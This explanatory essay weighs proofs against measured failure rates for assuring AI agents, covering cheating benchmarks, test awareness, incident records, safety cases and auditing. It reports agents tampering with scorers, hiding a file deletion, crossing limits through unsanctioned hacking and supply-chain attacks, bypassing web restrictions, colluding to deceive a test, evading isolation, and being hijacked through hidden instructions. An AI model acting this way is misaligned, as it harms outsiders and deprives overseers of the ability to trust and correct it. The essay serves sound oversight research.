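In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose guarantees that cover harm itself, based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows, in a form others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Where neither is possible, the researchers would accept an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing.

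Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence in very capable systems. Testers can miss serious faults, and a system might behave well only because it recognises the test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

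The comparison with bridges supports Dalrymple and colleagues' case for theory, but bridge engineers can calculate loads from well-tested laws. The clinic has no such laws for what its world model would have to predict, which includes which gloves will arrive, who will wear them and who is allergic to latex. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the possible effects where it can. The clinic's model could do this by treating every glove as latex unless the supplier provides a certificate, but the agent would then have to turn down many suitable gloves.

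The verifier may soon be the easiest of the three components to build. AI can now produce machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so proving that a small monitor enforces its rules should become easy.

That leaves the specification and the world model. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, so it would accept a valid proof about the calendar rule even if the rule were missing the word "bulk". Somebody also has to notice that the clinic's contract doesn't mention latex. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of specifications learned by a system. A single oversight would then matter less, but learned specifications can also be wrong, and people would need to measure how often.

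## What measured failure rates can show about AI agents

Nobody knows how to write a formal rule against deception or dishonest shortcuts, but people can often recognise them in finished work and count them. Overseers can use these counts to compare agents on behaviour that no contract covers. One model may cheat far more often than another even when both use the same tools under the same monitor.

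Measured failure rates can differ greatly between agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also gives scores of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An overseer could not choose among these models using any proof available today.

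### How the cheating test works

According to Faisal, each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

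A model's score is the average of its cheating rates in the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. The company pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A person or program has to decide whether each run counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants cheats in the tasks so that software can detect their use automatically. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, found a language-model judge highly effective, but only in unambiguous cases. Researchers at the US standards agency NIST used a tool to search old test records for cheating and checked each reported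 case by hand, but they caution that the tool may have missed some cases.

Scoring errors matter most for models that rarely cheat. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would then have a measured cheating rate of about 1.8%, and more than half of its flagged runs would be honest. For a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs, the same error would add less than half a percentage point.

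### Why repeated runs are not independent trials

Running the 25 scenarios more times measures an agent's behaviour in them more precisely, but doesn't show how it would behave in other scenarios. Suppose an agent always cheats in one of the 25 and never in the others. Its score is 4%, and would still be 4% if Gray Swan ran each scenario 500 times. But if 4% of all such scenarios make this agent cheat, its score on a new set of 25 would be 0% about 36% of the time, and 8% or more about 26% of the time.

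Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent runs would carry the same information. With n runs in total, m runs per scenario, and a correlation r between runs of the same scenario, the answer is

n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

If the correlation (r) between the outcomes of runs in the same scenario is 0.5, then 1,000 runs spread evenly over 25 scenarios give about as much information about the failure rate as 49 independent runs, and 10,000 give about as much as 50. Researchers have to write more scenarios to narrow the confidence interval much further.

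The published intervals are wide. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of that width. Even an agent that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios, with 95% confidence.

The test can still distinguish the best models from the worst. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash either always or never cheated in each scenario, which would make its score as uncertain as possible, the interval would run from about 44% to 82%. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is much less certain. Gray Swan could examine it by comparing the two models scenario by scenario, since some scenarios probably elicit more cheating from every model than others do.

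These intervals don't account for how the researchers chose the scenarios. A scenario can reveal cheating only if it offers a way to cheat, and much office work may offer none. An agent that cheats in 4.1% of the scenarios may cheat in a much smaller share of a customer's tasks, or in a larger share if those tasks are harder to do honestly.

### Ruling out one disaster a year

Suppose copies of an agent take 10 million consequential actions a day, such as payments and deletions, and the public will accept at most one disaster a year, or one in 3.65 billion actions. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit would take about 11 billion representative trials without a disaster, by the rule of three. That is equivalent to three years of all the copies' combined workload.

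Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a company can test thousands of copies at once. At one cent per trial, 11 billion trials would cost about $110 million, which a large AI company could afford. Making the trials representative is much harder. They would have to include the rare circumstances that lead to disasters, in roughly the right proportions, and nobody has a list of those circumstances.

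Instead of counting disasters, researchers can measure something more common, as they do with road deaths. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument for treating everyday cheating as a warning. There is some evidence for a link. Faisal notes Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misbehaviour. But nobody knows whether halving the cheating rate would halve the number of disasters. Researchers can check how many serious car crashes kill someone, but agents have caused too few disasters for a similar check.

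### Exposure, benchmarks, incident reports and task mix

Crash rates are measured per mile, which means roughly the same thing for every car, but agents have no comparable unit. Suppose two agents each make one harmful tool call in every 50 tasks, but one makes 10 calls per task and the other makes 100. They do harm equally often per task, but the second looks ten times safer per call. Failures are probably best counted per opportunity to do a particular kind of harm, such as each time an agent meets a restriction it could get around. The equivalent rate for Waymo's cars is the share of stopped school buses they passed.

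Two failure rates reported in 2026 show how much the choice of cases matters. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. When Anthropic searched its own hacking tests, it found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026).

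The first rate is about 5,000 times the second, but AISI's tests weren't necessarily 5,000 times more dangerous. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic counted only cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system, while the nine AISI runs included other kinds of unsanctioned action. Neither rate is much evidence of how an agent that books meetings with its safeguards on would behave.

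The measured failure rates also lack a human benchmark. Nobody seems to have tested office workers on the 25 cheating scenarios to see, for example, how many would delete another team's file. A study by Gray Swan and Stanford found that specialised agents can outperform most human cybersecurity professionals, but it compared their skill, not how often they overstep the limits of the job.

For ordinary mistakes, an overseer could build a benchmark from existing records. Suppose the clinic's purchasing clerk gets 1 order in 200 wrong. If the agent makes mistakes half as often, the clinic would need about 4,000 of the agent's orders to have a roughly 80% chance of showing that it does better than the clerk. A hospital group could collect that many fairly quickly. But the clinic would have to define a wrong order the same way for the clerk and the agent, and count the clerk's unreported mistakes.

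Robotaxi companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, whereas most public records of agent failures are voluntary. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from users. A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed in the same period.

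*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's register, takes 18 of its cases from the evaluator's own tests but leaves out some of the cheating found there. None of the agents in it managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that erased the evidence would probably not appear in the register. The OECD also runs an incident monitor. Its entry on Anthropic's hacking tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a machine-written summary and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

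Outside evaluators may supply better evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments. This arrangement could go further than the IIHS study of Waymo, in which the researchers had to accept the company's mileage figures without verifying them. However, it covers only one developer, which agreed to take part.

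Agents still lack a stable mix of tasks. Waymo's cars drive the same streets each month, but people keep giving agents new kinds of work. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, try to define a stable mix by generating test scenarios from an industry's regulations. An agent that passes receives a certificate for a stated set of duties. In their pilot study, these scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on invented users. The regulation-based scenarios' advantage over those produced by asking a language model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

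Tuan and Sanyal also describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulated tests found the faulty setting. By themselves, 27 cases without a failure would put the failure rate below about 11%, but that average would not reveal a fault concentrated in one kind of name.

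### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often tell from the text it reads that a task is a test, so its failure rate in tests may understate its failure rate in real work. If a model recognised 90% of test runs and never cheated in those, a measured cheating rate of 0.8% would mean that it cheated in 8% of the runs it thought were real work. Crash rates for cars don't have this problem, because a car's braking doesn't depend on whether anyone is counting its crashes.

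An agent that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in real use, because it may do things it would avoid if it believed its surroundings were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude broke into real systems. Testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

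The AISI incident is evidence that this is not the full explanation. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept its code. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, does not settle how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

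Tests are therefore more informative when they find bad behaviour than when they don't. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If the models recognised the tests, that did not stop them from cheating. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four models tested as coding assistants inside an AI company, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could have produced the same result.

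Safety precautions may make it easier for agents to recognise that they are being tested. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the agents, but it also gives the agents a clue, because most real offices have a working internet connection.

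### Attackers who search for failures

People deliberately look for the inputs that make an agent fail. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried more than 272,000 times to hijack agents through hidden instructions, without the user noticing. They succeeded against all 13 models.

An average failure rate is a poor guide to this danger, which depends heavily on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts broke the safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so practically all of them should have succeeded, but only 1,179 did, with an average of 133 breaks each. A few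 skilled people can therefore cause most of the failures.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks on one model also work on others. It is therefore more useful for an overseer to know how much effort it takes to break an agent than how often it fails on average. A good cheating score can't replace this kind of test either. According to Faisal, Google's newest models cheated more often than the leaders but were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions.

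### Copies that fail together

Suppose an agent's copies cause one harmful failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, the overseer sees about one a day and can learn from each. If the copies share a fault that some rare event triggers, the same average could mean 3,650 failures on a single day every ten years. A year's record would then have about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

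Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop raised the same concern about fleets of driverless cars. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

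Neighbouring agents might cheat together simply because they face the same temptation, so Vaid also varied what the agents saw. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem, where agents cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if their earlier record had been empty.

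Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated often in groups, so testing single agents may badly underestimate a team's failure rate. Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. Because the agents communicated, the case is statistically much closer to one trial than to 1,200 independent trials.

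Shared software also has a benefit, because engineers who find a fault in the model can correct or withdraw every copy, which nobody can do with human employees. This helps most when a fault causes small harms before large ones.

### A new model every few weeks

Waymo's critics complain that its record combines several versions of its software, and AI agents change even faster. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon are dated six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%.

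If a company switched its agents to each new model release, it would use each model for about 12 days. If a model took 10 million actions a day over that period without causing a disaster, the company could conclude only that the model causes fewer than about 90 disasters a year.

Records from older versions can help only if the versions resemble each other. In Jang's insurance model for driverless cars, the parameter τ measures how much versions differ, and the earlier example set it at 0.5. Four of Google's cheating scores (8.0%, 18.6%, 19.5% and 62.8%) suggest a value of about 0.85, though this estimate uses only four scores and some of their spread is noise. With that value, a new model could easily cheat five times as often as the average version, or a fifth as often.

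Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Less than two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating score on Gray Swan's list. The two tests measure different things, so the later result doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

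Testers can repeat a whole test on every release, which is impossible with 271 million miles of driving. Overseers may be able to keep using an older model until they have results for the new one. Rare failures remain the problem, because a quick test cannot reveal them and evidence from real use has to be collected again for each new model.

### What records of real use reveal, and how late

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude's behaviour in tests and in employees' everyday use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact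 minimal.

These records reveal failures that a test designer might never think of. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude sent the police an invented tip. According to Fortune, Claude sent the tip in July, and police in Philadelphia called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

Other failures took longer to find. Anthropic checked its hacking tests only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its search missed a set of transcripts that staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

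Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is substantial evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's tests, though a model may overlook the same things when it reviews transcripts as when it writes them. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, so they are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

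AISI noticed its own incident much sooner than Anthropic noticed its January one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began. The team could spot the transfers without first interpreting what the agents had written. Anthropic's incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 was already in use by the time the company found it.

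## Arguments that combine proof and measurement

Engineers can prove that the clinic's purchasing agent never spends more than €500 if three assumptions hold, and can count how often those assumptions fail. Some researchers therefore want both a proof for everything that people can specify exactly and measurements of whatever the proof assumes. RSS already works partly this way, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their driving rules but measure the sensors' error rates.

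### Adding up the ways a proof can fail

The clinic's agent can overspend only if at least one of the three assumptions, A1 to A3, is false. The chance of overspending is therefore no higher than the chance that at least one of them fails, and that is no higher than the sum of their separate chances:

P(overspending) ≤ P(A1 fails) + P(A2 fails) + P(A3 fails).

The sum may be too high, because it counts a task twice if two assumptions fail in it, but it cannot be too low. Suppose the failure rates are:

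| Assumption | Chance of failure per task | How the clinic could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the payment tool charges exactly the amount in the call | 1 in 10,000 | Compare the bank statement with the monitor's log |
| A2: the monitor handles one payment at a time | 2 in 10,000 | Look for overlapping payments in the log |
| A3: the agent has no other way to spend money | 5 in 100,000 | Look for purchases that are missing from the log |

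The agent then overspends in at most 3.5 tasks in 10,000, or about one in 2,900.

Engineers add the failure rates of the assumptions because one broken assumption is enough to undo the proof. The assumptions don't have to fail independently for this to work. If they tend to fail together, the true chance that at least one fails is lower than the sum. Mobileye's calculation for its sensors does need independence, because it multiplies failure rates.

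The bound covers only the harm that the contract rules out. The agent could still stay within its budget and buy the wrong gloves.

### Counting broken assumptions instead of disasters

The combined argument takes more testing than measuring overspending directly. By the rule of three, about 8,600 tasks without overspending would show that the rate is below 3.5 in 10,000, whereas showing that A3 fails in fewer than 5 tasks in 100,000 takes 60,000 tasks without a failure. The combined argument also gives less confidence. Each of its three 95% limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the clinic can be only 85% confident that all three are right.

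The bound can be lowered because a broken assumption seldom does harm. Two overlapping payments, for example, break the budget only if the total is already close to €500. Engineers can therefore multiply each term in the sum by the chance that the failure leads to overspending, which they can measure by causing the failure in a test copy of the system. Suppose they stage each of the three failures 3,000 times and the agent never overspends. Each failure then leads to overspending less than once in 1,000 times, and the bound falls to 3.5 in 10 million. To show this directly, the clinic would have to watch about 8.6 million tasks. The staged failures can replace this observation only because the proof rules out every other route to overspending, and only if they resemble real failures.

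Broken assumptions are easy to count when a machine can record them in ordinary use. For example, a driverless car can log every time the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, whether or not anyone crashes.

Other assumptions fail without being recorded. A car that drives steadily across ice may never detect that it could not have stopped there. If the clinic's agent opened a credit account with a supplier, the purchases would not appear in the log or the bank statement until the bill arrived. The sum also leaves out failures of unwritten assumptions, because nobody counts them.

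Rare disasters also remain a problem. If the public will accept one disaster in 3.65 billion actions, and a single monitor failure could cause a disaster, engineers have to show that the monitor fails less than once in 3.65 billion actions. That takes as much data as counting the disasters would. Attackers make the measured rates even less useful because they look for tasks in which an assumption fails.

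### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois have developed this approach for vehicles that rely on cameras and neural networks. They argue that a vehicle can be provably safe without perfect perception, as long as its perception errors stay within a known range. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as it stood in January 2024. The researchers first prove that the vehicle's control software is safe if the vehicle perceives its surroundings perfectly. They then work out how much perception error the software can tolerate, specify that range in a "perception contract", and measure how often the neural network stays within it.

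Quanta compares this to driving with a faulty speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit. Similarly, if an RSS car needs a gap of 43 metres and its sensors may overstate the gap by up to 2 metres, it should keep a measured gap of at least 45 metres.

Mitra's team has used this method to prove the safety of lane-tracking systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees on drones that land on aircraft carriers, and Boeing found in simulation that the method improved an aeroplane's alignment with the runway. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) notes that most earlier applications involved a single vehicle following a lane, a much simpler task than driving through a city.

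Conformal prediction is one of several ways to find the range of error. It turns past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose a neural network estimates an aeroplane's position from camera images, and engineers record its largest error on 9,999 images for which they know the true position. If a new image comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to have the largest error of all 10,000, so the chance that its error exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 1 in 10,000. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a runtime monitor for a system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways. The monitor allows an action only if it would be safe in every position within the error limit.

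The chances add up here too. If the aeroplane takes 100 images on its way to the runway, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit could be as high as 1%.

The weakest assumption is that new images come from the same conditions as the old ones. Fog or low sun could make large errors much more common, and the calculation would not reveal the change. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses part of this problem by letting the error limit vary with the vehicle's state, but engineers still need data from each state.

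In *ScenicProver* (2025), a simulated drone has to stay inside a corridor in windy weather. It finds its position by satellite and by camera, and each sensor has a contract that limits its error under stated conditions, such as good satellite reception or light wind. A proof shows that the drone stays inside the corridor whenever all the conditions hold, so simulated flights are needed only for the remaining cases. If those cases made up 5% of real flights, and the drone left the corridor in at most 2% of them, it would leave the corridor in at most 0.1% of all flights. However, the proof also assumes limits on how the drone responds to commands in wind, which *ScenicProver* suggests establishing in a wind tunnel.

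### Provable probabilistic safety

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers prove a machine's chance of failure is below a stated limit θ, rather than prove that it never fails. "Embodied" systems are AI systems with a physical body, such as driverless cars and household robots. The chance of failure is averaged over all the situations the machine will meet, and engineers would keep lowering θ as the machine improves. Examples of such limits are one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft, one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate for driverless cars of 5 in 10 million of the population, which half the respondents in a survey would accept.

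Supporters of combining proof and measurement argue mostly that the alternatives have failed. Formal methods work for simple systems, but the computation grows exponentially as the surroundings become more complex, and nobody has proved that a driverless car will never crash in real traffic. Testing in a simulator can seriously underestimate the risk, and testing on real roads is slow, expensive and dangerous.

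He and colleagues also want to avoid explicit assumptions about the surroundings, such as a maximum braking rate, because these make a machine too cautious. They would represent the surroundings as a probability distribution, draw many situations from it, and use statistics to prove the limit.

This makes the distribution the weakest assumption. Suppose a car crashes on one icy trip in 100, and on one trip in 10 million from all other causes. If the engineers' model has ice on one trip in 100,000, the calculated crash rate is 2 in 10 million trips, below a limit of 5 in 10 million. If ice really occurs on one trip in 1,000, the true rate is about 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. He and colleagues criticise simulators for this same mismatch, and a proof that relies on a modelled distribution has the same problem. If the assumption is explicit,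 engineers can at least check it on the road.

### A three-layer design for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the idea to agents. They argue that no single safety check can be enough, because the information it would need becomes available at different times. They illustrate this with a care-home robot that a language model controls. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and not to disturb anyone who is resting. Three layers check the plan:

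- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those in which the robot may work. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so it blocks that visit.
- The functional layer controls movement from moment to moment. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

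Each layer has a contract, and each layer's guarantees are the next layer's assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues give the sum-of-assumptions bound in another form. If the layers keep their contracts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three keep them with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. They prefer a more exact calculation that multiplies each layer's success rate given that the earlier layers succeeded. For example, if the user layer succeeds in 98% of tasks, the operational layer in 97% of those, and the functional layer in 99% of the tasks where both succeed, the robot completes about 94% of tasks safely. If the operational layer's true rate were 93%, the total would drop to about 90%.

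The evidence for the design is indirect. In one benchmark, none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60%, and the agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30%) than on safe content (68%). Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it. Their proof that three layers are the minimum also depends partly on its definitions, because they would count a single program that made all three checks at the right times as having three layers. It is also less clear what the functional layer would do for the clinic, because an office agent has no arm or wheels.

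The weakest assumption is that somebody can measure the layers' success rates. Bensalem and colleagues discuss several obstacles. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistics for independent trials don't apply. The rates also have to be measured again whenever a developer replaces the model. The user layer has a more basic problem, because measuring its success rate requires reliably judging whether each plan did what the person wanted. Bensalem and colleagues list translating people's intentions into checkable rules as an open problem.

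### Safety cases

In all these arguments, someone must still decide whether the proof and the measurements together are enough. Engineers in dangerous industries set out the reasoning behind such decisions in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

A safety case has three kinds of part, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The clinic's safety case might look like this:

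- Claim: the agent overspends in fewer than 3.5 tasks in 10,000.
- Argument: overspending requires A1, A2 or A3 to fail, and their failure rates add up to no more than that.
- Evidence: the proof, the bank statements and the monitor's log.

Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to see. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results. The example gives no reason why a system that fails those tests could not carry out such an attack.

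Koopman led the work on UL 4600, the main standard for driverless-car safety cases, which was first published in the United States in 2020. It lists the subjects that a safety case must cover but doesn't set pass marks or require a particular technology. Companies must also choose measurements that would show, once the cars are in use, that a claim in the safety case is no longer true, which is close to counting broken assumptions.

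Before releasing new software, Waymo assesses it against a set of readiness criteria, including how well it avoids collisions in staged conflicts, the crash rate predicted by simulations, and whether it follows traffic rules. Managers then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The August 2025 release presumably passed such a review, but cars running it drove past stopped school buses.

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear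 power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards that such a case would have to rely on. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises it. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI prevents harm by isolating the model from the internet and monitoring everything it writes, rather than by trusting the model to behave well.

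That isolation is an assumption, and OpenAI has seen it fail. On 20 September an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Monitoring let OpenAI learn from the failure before anyone came to serious harm, which is the main reason to monitor assumptions. But OpenAI can't tell from one detected breach how many others the monitoring missed.

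### Can a company write a safety case for any conclusion?

A company usually writes the safety case for a product it wants to release. It can choose the claims, look for evidence that supports them and stop when the document is convincing. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

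Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly. In their view, engineers should start the safety case when they start the design, use it to record each hazard and what they did about it, and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not only because they passed the final tests. By this standard, many safety cases for AI come too late, since developers write them after training to justify a release. OpenAI's proposal to require documents during training answers part of this criticism.

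The reply shows how to improve a safety case, but companies with deadlines still have the same reasons to write a poor one. Some AI researchers suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak reasons not to try using both, because a reviewer who reads only one side has to find the missing evidence alone. It would also help if companies had to state in advance which findings would make them withdraw a claim.

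Even an honestly written safety case can go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build on a model that another company controls and may change without notice. If the clinic's supplier replaced the model, the proof about the budget would still hold, but the measured failure rate for A3 would not, because a new model might be better at finding other ways to spend money.

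### What an outside auditor could check

When a company relies on a proof, an auditor can rerun the proof checker and confirm that the monitor in use is the one the proof covers. The auditor can also try forbidden actions to see whether the monitor blocks them. These checks are quick and require little trust in the company. For example, OpenAI has built a central control that is supposed to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and an auditor could give the order and time the response. The auditor needs more judgement to decide whether the contract forbids the right things and lists all its assumptions.

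When a company relies on a record, the auditor needs the raw logs, including the number of tasks as well as failures. The auditor can then reclassify a random sample and compare the results with the company's. A small sample is little help with rare failures, since 300 tasks without a failure show only that the rate is below 1%.

An auditor can test how well the company counts broken assumptions by secretly planting, say, 100 of them in its logs. If the company's software finds 50 of those and also reports 10 real ones, the true number of real ones is probably closer to 20. This works only for the kinds of failure that the auditor thinks to plant.

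*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes an agreement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic reached with the White House on 3 December 2026. By 31 December, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

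The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor cannot check this until somebody defines "unexpected". A company could turn this requirement into a contract by listing the systems that each agent may reach. The auditor could then compare the list with the network's records, which is how AISI's security team spotted its incident. The auditor could also calculate the number of breaches per run.

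OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such rules matter for the new auditors too, because each company will choose and presumably pay its own.

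The White House agreement has other weaknesses. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies must also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may have no standards to audit against.
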